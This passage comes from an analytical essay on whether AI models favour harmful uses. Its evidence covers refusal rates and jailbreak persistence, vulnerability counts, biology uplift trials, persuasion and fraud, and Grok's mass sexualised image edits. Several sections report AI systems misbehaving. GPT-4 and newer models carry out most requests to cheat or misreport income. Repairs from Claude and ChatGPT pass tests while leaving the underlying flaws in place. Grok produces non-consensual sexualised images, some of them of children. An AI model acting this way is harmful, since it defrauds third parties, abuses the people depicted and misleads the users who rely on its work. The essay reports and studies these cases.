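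That doesn't make the trait unreal. Businesses that build on a model often write its standing instructions, and people who use the product encounter the resulting behaviour. Resistance to instructions is also a disposition, and it varies between models. Most of the exceptions in the study involved introversion, where one of Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly followed its instructions, with a correlation of 0.12. For misuse, how far a user can shift the model's behaviour matters most, since the developer presumably isn't trying to commit the fraud.

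Training for one trait can also alter others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained and instructed eight open models to express one of fifteen values, such as honesty or humour, then gave them 500 harmful instructions. Steering models towards empathy, honesty or respect for the law made them refuse more often than before. Steering them towards violence or deception made them refuse less often, and steering them towards creativity reduced refusals even more. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

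A developer who wants a livelier writing assistant could therefore unintentionally make it more willing to help with harm. This supports the idea that training creates dispositions, since behaviour changed while ability didn't. An update made for unrelated reasons may also remove a model's willingness to refuse. Arora and colleagues found, however, that instructions accounted for most of the change in models that had already been through post-training. One such model, from the French company Mistral, expressed the chosen value in 2.8% of its replies at first, 4.5% after the extra training alone, and 42.9% with an instruction alone.

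Good behaviour may also fail to carry over from one kind of situation to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that, in older Claude models, much depends on what the training teaches. Training on cases resembling a test raised the score on that test but didn't help in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked much better, and almost eliminated the model's own bad behaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected it only in narrow contexts.

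Millière argues that current methods give models only "shallow behavioral dispositions", which attackers defeat by setting one norm against another, for example by making a refusal look unhelpful. People can reason about which norm matters more in the circumstances, but in his view models lack a robust ability to do this, even those that reason step by step before answering. He calls existing methods a nonstarter for preventing misuse.

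That goes too far, because refusals can still hinder casual misusers, as Narayanan and Kapoor grant. Millière himself accepts that alignment training makes models much less likely to misbehave in regular use. Gray Swan's results show how much persistence could matter. If each attempt were independent and succeeded 1.4% of the time, a single attempt would nearly always fail, but 50 different attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. At 5.7%, 12 attempts would give the same chance. Attempts are not really independent, though, and a company may block an account long before the fiftieth.

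Later training can remove safeguards altogether, so a disposition to refuse lasts only until someone retrains the model.

Differences between models may persist even when the amount of bad behaviour changes with the circumstances. In *PropensityBench*, every model did worse when the forbidden tool had a harmless name, but the order of the twelve models hardly changed. The rank correlation between their scores with harmful and harmless names is 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. Pressure changed the order more. The rank correlation between scores with and without it is 0.64, largely because Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from third-best to second-worst, so testing that model only without pressure would have made it look like one of the safest. All these scores come from the same set of scenarios, so they can't show whether a model that resists a manager's pressure would also refuse a criminal's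 request.

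## Do a model's capabilities favour some harms over others?

Two models that refuse equally often can still add to different harms if they are good at different things. A model that refused nothing would help a fraudster more than a poisoner, because fraud is mostly writing and talking, while poisoning requires a physical substance. If the argument from breadth is right, a general improvement in ability should help all users about equally. On Morrow's view, the harms whose cost falls most should grow most, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outcome to depend on defences outside the model. Evidence can help decide between these predictions.

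### Why an even rise in ability can have uneven effects

Suppose a new model makes reading, writing and calculating ten times faster for everyone. A job that consists entirely of such work now takes a tenth of the time, but a job that also needs hands and materials speeds up much less. If f is the share of the job that the model can do, and s is how many times faster it does that share, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

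1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to four jobs that each used to take 100 hours, with s = 10 and invented values of f.

| Job | Share the model can do | Hours with the model | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an email fraud | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Making a weapon in a laboratory | 10% | 91 | 1.1 |
| Writing a grant application | 100% | 10 | 10 |
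| Building a house | 10% | 91 | 1.1 |

A model helps a fraudster far more than a weapon-maker, because making a weapon also takes physical work. But it helps a grant applicant just as much as it helps the fraudster. The need for physical work can therefore make a model favour some harms over others without making it favour harm over legitimate work.

People also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model with public weights, counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, because real attackers can try repeatedly. For chemistry and biology, it reported average scores. A model that breaks into a system 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, but a company couldn't use a model that got its accounts right 1% of the time. Unreliable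 models may therefore become useful to attackers before they are useful to people who have to be right every time.

This advantage for the attacker shrinks as models become reliable, and further improvement can then help the defender more than the attacker. A company with a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 attacks has only a 37% chance of stopping them all. If its chance of stopping each attack rises to 99.9%, its chance of stopping them all rises to 90%.

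Tasks also differ in how easily someone can check the result. An attacker who tries a stolen password sees at once whether it works, and can discard a thousand failures. A repair to faulty software is harder to check, because it has to close every route an attacker might take and leave the rest of the program working. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The team chose hard cases, and their developers have since released better models, but repairs are still hard to check.

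A software patch protects only those who install it. If 95% of 10,000 organisations install one within a month, attackers still have 500 targets, and one method of attack may work on all of them. Fraud is harder to fix because no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

Defenders have advantages too. They can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, and an AI developer can give them a new model before anyone else. Rescorla notes that Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. It is hard to work out from first principles which side gains more as models become more capable, so this has to be measured one domain at a time.

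### Software flaws

Models have become much better at finding security flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

The number of publicly recorded flaws, each listed as a CVE, has also surged. It rose from 48,150 new CVEs in all of 2025 to 97,664 in 2026 by 14 November, according to the tracking site CVE.ICU, cited in *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws, puts the 2026 total slightly higher, at 100,222, and its researcher Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI. Microsoft's monthly security release covered about 100 flaws on average before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's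 only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a blog post from Cisco's security unit Talos.

A flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share is holding steady. If the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. On these figures, that number would have risen from about 670 in 2025 to 1,363 so far in 2026.

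Other counts show slower growth. Talos uses a list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figures, which compare monthly averages for 2025 with those for January to August 2026 and include a separate count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is public.

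| What was counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CVEs (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November 2026 | +103% |
| New CVEs (Talos) | | | +105% over a year |
| Additions to CISA's list (Talos) | | | +37% over a year |
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.5 | 18 | +71% |
| Zero-days per month (Google) | 8 | 11 | +38% |

CISA adds a flaw to its list only when it has evidence of an attack, so flaws that became public this autumn may be added later, as Hinton (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The number of entries also doesn't measure the number of victims, because attackers reuse the same flaw against many organisations. By 27 November the list had grown by 324 entries, compared with 224 for 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

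Dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded also has problems. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock deliberately omits this ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds records without changing how safe any software is. None of these comparisons has a control group, so we cannot use them to determine how many of the extra attacks AI caused.

#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

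The number of recorded flaws is also a poor measure of defence, because a known flaw is still dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives companies and open-source projects access to Mythos so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the flaws that it has itself found in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked "fixed", according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

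Those numbers exaggerate the gap, though it is real. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared them with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 findings with a published repair, including those whose maintainers never replied to Anthropic's report. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to maintainers, because people have to check most findings first. Maintainers have therefore fixed about 12% of the findings reported to them, whereas dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%. The ledger also excludes anything that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

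Even so, finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and false alarms take up their time. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's scanner produced 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The project rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low in severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

Attackers don't seem to be making much use of the vulnerabilities Anthropic has found. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to the company and knows of attacks using two of them. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was so far helping people who research flaws more than those who exploit them.

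#### The time between a fix and its installation

When a company releases a software fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. This used to take skill and patience, but Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have AI do it than to look for new flaws (Greig, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, 2026). The researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws mainly to fast attacks on flaws already made public.

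One example is a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. An AI agent working for security researchers found it, and its disclosure in early 2026 was meant to help defenders. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of the disclosure, and five more within seven days. Attackers could use the researchers' discovery against anyone who hadn't yet installed the update.

Measurements of this delay disagree. VulnCheck puts the median time from publication to exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. But 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. The companies must be sampling or counting differently, because these figures cannot both describe the same set of flaws. VulnCheck's trend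 is more informative than either company's estimate of the delay, because it compares two periods using one company's data.

The advantage could move to defenders later. Dontje and her co-author argue that there is only so much old code to search. AI has been finding familiar kinds of flaw, and after researchers discovered a new kind, format string flaws, in 2000, the number found rose until 2005 and then fell. Developers can also use AI to check new code before they release it. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, also expects software to end up harder to attack than ever, after a dangerous transition. Dontje and deSouza both work for companies that sell security products. Rescorla, who thinks the current situation favours attackers, doubts that most maintainers can fix old code before attackers with similar tools find the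 same flaws. He thinks AI could instead rewrite old programs in languages that prevent some kinds of flaw, but nobody yet knows how secure those rewrites would be.

For software as a whole, the evidence shows that both attackers and defenders are doing more, but it doesn't show that AI clearly favours harm. Attackers are exploiting between a third more flaws and twice as many, depending on the count. Researchers are finding about twice as many, and Microsoft's monthly release covers more than ten times as many as it did before June. The same ability probably favours defenders at a company that repairs and updates its software quickly, and attackers at a hospital that updates once a year.

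This mostly supports the view that risk comes from the setting. It fits less well with the 2024 assessment by Kapoor and colleagues, which found little added risk from open models and assumed that the offence–defence balance would not shift dramatically. The counts of exploited flaws don't show a dramatic shift, but they have risen too much to keep assuming that the added risk is small.

### Biology

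In biology, researchers have tested novices both at a computer and in a laboratory, which helps show how much the physical step matters. These studies measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with a model than with the other resources they have.

Language models give novices a large uplift on biology tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also allowed a comparison with experts who had only the internet, and novices with models did better than the experts on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models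 could provide.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from the laboratory. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks, without a teacher or written instructions. Their five tasks together model a workflow with both legitimate and dangerous uses. A group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

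Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core of the workflow, compared with five without (6.6%). Models may still have helped with parts of the work. On the task where they seemed to help most, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. If models had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

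Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubled it. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain in the laboratory from these models, though the outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison with the computer-based study.

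The participants' own impressions are consistent with this. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Watching someone perform a technique may teach it better than reading a description, and a model's mistake can waste days of laboratory work before anyone notices.

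These models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of what today's much stronger ones could do. People may also get better at using them. Rescorla expects AI to become more powerful in this field as automated laboratories become common, because they would take over some of the manual work that limited the novices. For some weapons, however, knowledge has not been the main obstacle for a long time. He cites an old experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published sources, and points out that the materials are much harder to get.

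The trial doesn't show that models favour harm, since its participants were not trying to hurt anyone and a well-meaning student would presumably get the same help. Models may still help a lone attacker more than a student, who usually has a teacher to ask. Nobody in the trial had a teacher, so it was a fair test of how much a model helps someone working alone, but not of how much it helps a student who is already being taught. Defenders also face physical limits, because people still have to test and manufacture a vaccine that a model might suggest in an afternoon.

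On this evidence, mid-2025 models helped with harmful and beneficial laboratory work by a similar and fairly small amount. The practical difficulty of laboratory work held novices back more than a lack of information did, which again supports the view that risk depends on the setting. The models helped people far more with desk work than with laboratory work, so they would have favoured harms that require only desk work. This counts against the assumption that a general-purpose model must help equally with all kinds of work.

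### Persuasion and fraud

Persuasion needs no laboratory, so a language model can do nearly all of it. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Most participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models that was trying to change their minds. The researchers then compared participants' views with those of a control group. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

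Conversations with a model changed people's views more than reading a short message from it did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference, and the model's size mattered less than its training and instructions. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and changing the instructions by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was for the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence.

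Many of those facts were wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-4o that instruction, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. More generally, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In one sense this ability is even-handed, since a model can argue for either side of an issue, and a health service can use it as well as a propagandist can. But the loss of accuracy may favour people who don't care about the truth. If a model produces 100 claims and 38 are false, an honest campaigner has to find and remove the 38, while a dishonest one can use all 100. How much this matters depends on whether the false claims help persuade people. If they are only a by-product of making many claims quickly, an honest campaigner could remove them and still persuade people nearly as well, with some extra work.

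The experiments also don't test whether a model can get people's attention. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, but most voters would close the chat. The results are also weak evidence about fraud, because changing someone's mind about housing policy is very different from getting them to hand over their savings.

However, all four reasons for uneven effects suggest that models favour fraud. Fraud needs no physical step, a fraudster can profit from one victim after failing with thousands, he knows an attempt has worked when the money arrives, and defences have to reach everyone who owns a telephone. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a fake version of her daughter claimed to be in legal trouble, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs to someone using a clone of his business partner's voice. People have long recognised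 one another by face and voice, and no widely accepted system replaces these on the internet.

Copying a person's voice has legitimate uses, such as dubbing films or helping people who are losing the ability to speak. But those uses need the speaker's cooperation, and older methods could already serve some of them. Live impersonation used to require a rare talent. By Morrow's reasoning, the difficulty of copying a voice has therefore fallen further for fraudsters than for film studios, and this is the capability I would most expect to favour harm.

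Two cases can't establish how large that tilt is, and no study cited here counts frauds committed with AI, frauds committed without it, and legitimate uses of the same tools.

In the political persuasion experiments, models became more persuasive for honest and dishonest users alike, though dishonest users may have gained more. How researchers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size, which gives some support to people who emphasise training. For fraud, the argument that models help harmful uses more than legitimate ones is stronger than the evidence. If better evidence confirms this difference, Morrow's account of falling costs would explain it well.

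### What the threat reports catch

Experiments show what people could do with a model, while companies' threat reports describe what attackers have done. Google is well placed to write such reports because it develops the Gemini models and investigates break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant.

In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day attack program that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. The program bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's makers, who released a fix, and the criminals' mistakes had probably already interfered with the program, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

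Later reports describe wider use. In September, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a national government, according to the headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that by November attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work on their own.

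These reports fit the evidence on software. They establish that criminals use AI for hacking, so it is hard to argue that the danger is only theoretical. They also suggest that AI especially helps weaker attackers, as Morrow's model predicts will happen when a task that used to take rare skill becomes easy.

We cannot tell from reported cases how common misuse is, because they include only what somebody caught. Google's researchers recognised the AI-built program partly by its tidy, textbook-style code and an invented severity score. A more careful criminal would have removed both. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer, and may be discovered only if the attack is. In its review of zero-days in 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that its figures might not include every case.

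A rise in reported cases may also come from better detection. If investigators caught 20 of 200 attacks in one year and 60 of 300 in the next, reported attacks would triple even though actual attacks rose by only half.

Comparisons between harms are even less reliable. Hacking leaves traces on a company's computers, which the company may pay investigators to study. The mother who sent $15,000 to a stranger may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, and if she does, the police may never learn which model the fraudster used. A security team's threat reports will therefore include many hacking cases whether or not AI favours hacking. An absence of reported biological attacks would be weak reassurance, because such attacks are so rare that years could pass without one even if the risk had doubled.

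The reports also do not count legitimate uses of the same abilities or estimate how many attackers would have succeeded without AI, so they cannot establish a use tendency on their own.

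## Do default behaviours change how much misuse occurs?

If defaults matter, a model that refuses harmful requests should prevent some harm, even when its users know what they want and other tools exist. Defenders of the neutral-tool view would expect little effect, because people who want to do wrong will find another way. Controlled experiments have tested part of this disagreement, and X ran a very large uncontrolled test in the winter of 2025–26.

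### Experiments on cheating through a machine

Morrow's cost model holds people's scruples fixed, but scruples may weaken when a machine carries out the act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

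In the first main study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or have a simple program do it. One group told the program exactly what to report for each number on the die. Another chose one of three sets of example reports to train it on: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. A further group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

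| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | about 75% |
| By choosing its training data | about 50% |
| By setting its goal | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of the people who were offered the program used it, however they had to instruct it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

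Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly fail to notice that they are cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to generate the false report.

The 15% figure makes the dial look worse than it is. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have scored 14%. Their choices weren't random, though, because between a third and a half of those who cheated this way chose maximum profit, compared with the sixth expected by chance. The differences between the groups also held when the team compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

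These results are about the interface. The program did whatever its settings required, so its willingness to cheat played no part.

The team then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a similar share to that with written rules, and people didn't ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. A version about tax found a small difference, with people asking a machine to declare 83% of their income on average and a person to declare 85%. Typing a request to a chatbot therefore seems to encourage cheating much less than turning a dial does.

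The agents' behaviour differed far more. OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they earned more if they complied. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other. In the tax version, where the tax went to the Red Cross, GPT-4 complied fully 61% of the time and people did so 26% of the time. However, GPT-4 and the human agents each declared all the income 35% of the time despite the instruction. Many people asked to hide all of someone's income hid only part of it, which GPT-4 rarely did.

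The team tested whether changing the model's default would help by adding one of three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the standing instructions, which a business normally controls, or at the end of the user's message. Without a warning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Any of the warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest, but the three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message.

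The requests were the same with and without the warnings, so the change in cheating came from the change in the model's instructions. This is good evidence that defaults affect whether an attempt succeeds, but developers would have to foresee each kind of cheating and forbid it by name. The models are old, though, and today's models may respond better to a general warning.

The die-roll game predicts some real behaviour, such as dodging fares on public transport. But the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents, and no identifiable person lost anything. The results are therefore more informative about people who might pad an expenses claim or post a fake review than about stalkers and organised fraudsters.

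The main experiments also gave people no chance to try another agent after a refusal. In a supplementary study, people could choose agents based on their past reports, and they preferred dishonest ones. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent when it was a machine. Likewise, when people can choose between models, some may respond to a refusal by switching to a model that complies.

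### Grok's image editing on X

X users can summon Grok by mentioning its account in a reply to anyone's post. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on the site with one click, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that image generation on X was free at first, with daily limits. Grok's account posted the resulting images publicly.

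On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

Many of the new images showed women in very little clothing. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

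| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised, photorealistic images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
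| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

Both used AI models to classify the images. The Times also checked a selection by hand, and the Center reviewed possible images of children by hand.

The estimates differ by 1.2 million images, and sampling error explains almost none of the gap. A random sample of 20,000 should give the share to within about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. The Center's two extra days also explain little, since they added only about 200,000 images of any kind.

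The difference in who was counted matters more. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that 81% of the people shown in minimal clothing in a separate sample of Grok's images appeared to be women. If the proportion was the same in the Center's 3 million images, about 2.4 million were of women, which would account for half of the gap. The rest may come from the Times's more conservative estimate and the Center's broad definition, which included anyone in swimwear or underwear.

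The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. The estimate is less certain because it rests on so few cases, but even the low end of its range would be about 19,000.

The Center's estimate may include images that weren't abusive, because its researchers did not examine the prompts or the original photographs and couldn't tell whether the person had consented or was already in a bikini. Some users surely edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did. But Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 95% were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. That makes consent unlikely in most cases, although not all of these posts asked for images. Bouchaud estimates that at least a quarter did.

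 Even if nine in ten of the people shown had agreed, 3 million images would still include 300,000 made without consent in eleven days.

The 14-fold rise covers every kind of image, so it does not by itself establish a use tendency. If about half of Grok's images were already sexualised in early December, harmless edits rose just as fast as sexualised ones. None of these counts goes back far enough to show what the share was then.

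A comparison with Grok's other uses on X is more suggestive. *Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges between Grok and users. More than half of the prompts asked it to check a fact or supply context, and only 0.4% were related to harassment. The categories don't match those in the image studies, and people who want to harass someone may prefer pictures. Still, the low share of harassment makes it hard to attribute the large number of images to X having unusually malicious users.

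### What happened after the limits

X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). On 14 January it announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. X said it would also block such images in Grok on X wherever they are illegal, as DW reports.

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall greatly reduced the number of images. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from about half in its 25 December–1 January sample to below 10% by 13–14 January.

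AI Forensics also found that verified users, who typically pay, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day at the height of the episode. If paying users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut this to roughly 108,000, still three times the daily average before Musk's post. If the sexualised share then fell from 50% to 10%, that would remove four-fifths of the remaining sexualised images. Together, the two changes would cut the daily number of sexualised images by about 96%.

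The share had already fallen below 10% when X announced its ban, so the announced ban can't explain all of the fall. A paywall reduces the number of images but changes their content only if subscribers ask for different things from other users. xAI may have begun tightening Grok's responses before X's announcement, or users may have been losing interest in the joke.

During the same fortnight, governments also opened investigations, the press covered the story heavily, and Musk threatened users with consequences. Paying customers are easier to trace than anonymous users, which may have deterred some of them even where Grok would have complied. Publicity could instead have increased misuse by making more people aware of the feature. Without a comparable site that made no changes, nobody can say how much of the fall came from the new defaults. The number of requests Grok refused would help,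 but xAI has not published it.

The evidence that Grok's responses changed is more direct. Conger and colleagues found that after the ban, Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test of the Grok chatbot itself. Nine reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The fall could easily be due to chance. By then, Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images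 on the same scale.

The scandal, the investigations and Musk's threats affected both the chatbot and the public account, yet the chatbot still complied with most requests. Publicity alone therefore doesn't explain why the account began refusing them, though it may explain part of the fall in the number of people asking.

The limits still had gaps months later. In June, IBTimes UK reported that such images were still on Grok's platform (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). Two US attorneys general have since sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

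### Where refused users can go

A refusal prevents less harm if the user gets the image somewhere else. Suppose a tool refuses 90 of 100 requests for abusive images, and 30 of those 90 users succeed with another tool. Users then get 40 images instead of 100. But if the other tool's images are three times as harmful, those 30 do as much harm as the 90 would have done, and the refusals don't reduce total harm.

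That possibility is realistic, because the nearest substitute for Grok's account was Grok's own app, where AI Forensics found far more explicit images, including full nudity. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports a mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content examined showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people making this content may have moved from X, but others may always have used the app for pornography. Herald Business reports that, according to former xAI employees, adult content accounts for more than half of Grok's traffic. Not all of that is misuse, since some of it, such as adult role-play, need not depict any real person. An image made in private may also do less damage than one posted under the victim's own photograph.

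Other tools are easy to find. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a Reddit post from July 2025 that advertised a Telegram bot for undressing people in pictures. The post attracted 380 replies with referral links, some probably posted by bots. Someone who doesn't want to use a tool themselves can ask a stranger to do it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post such requests and others fulfil them.

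#### Models made to depict one person

Users with more patience can download a model made for the purpose. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share open models, for variants trained to depict a particular real person. Most people make these with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. This can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

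The team found almost 35,000 such variants, nearly all on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 they examined closely, 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

These numbers show that a user who wants a picture of a well-known woman may not have to train anything. One account had uploaded 975 variants, so a few enthusiasts can do the technical work for many more people. The numbers don't measure how many abusive images people made. Someone who downloads a variant may make thousands of pictures or none, and not every variant is for sexual use, although many had tags or descriptions that suggested it.

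A new base model may also have increased the supply. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model that was better than its predecessors and cheap to adapt. By December 2024, 44% of the new Flux adaptations on Civitai were of real people. Falling costs would explain the jump in uploads well, but the timing alone can't prove that Flux caused it.

Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to this trade in a headline listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). People who had already downloaded a variant could still use it.

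#### Evidence from a closed website

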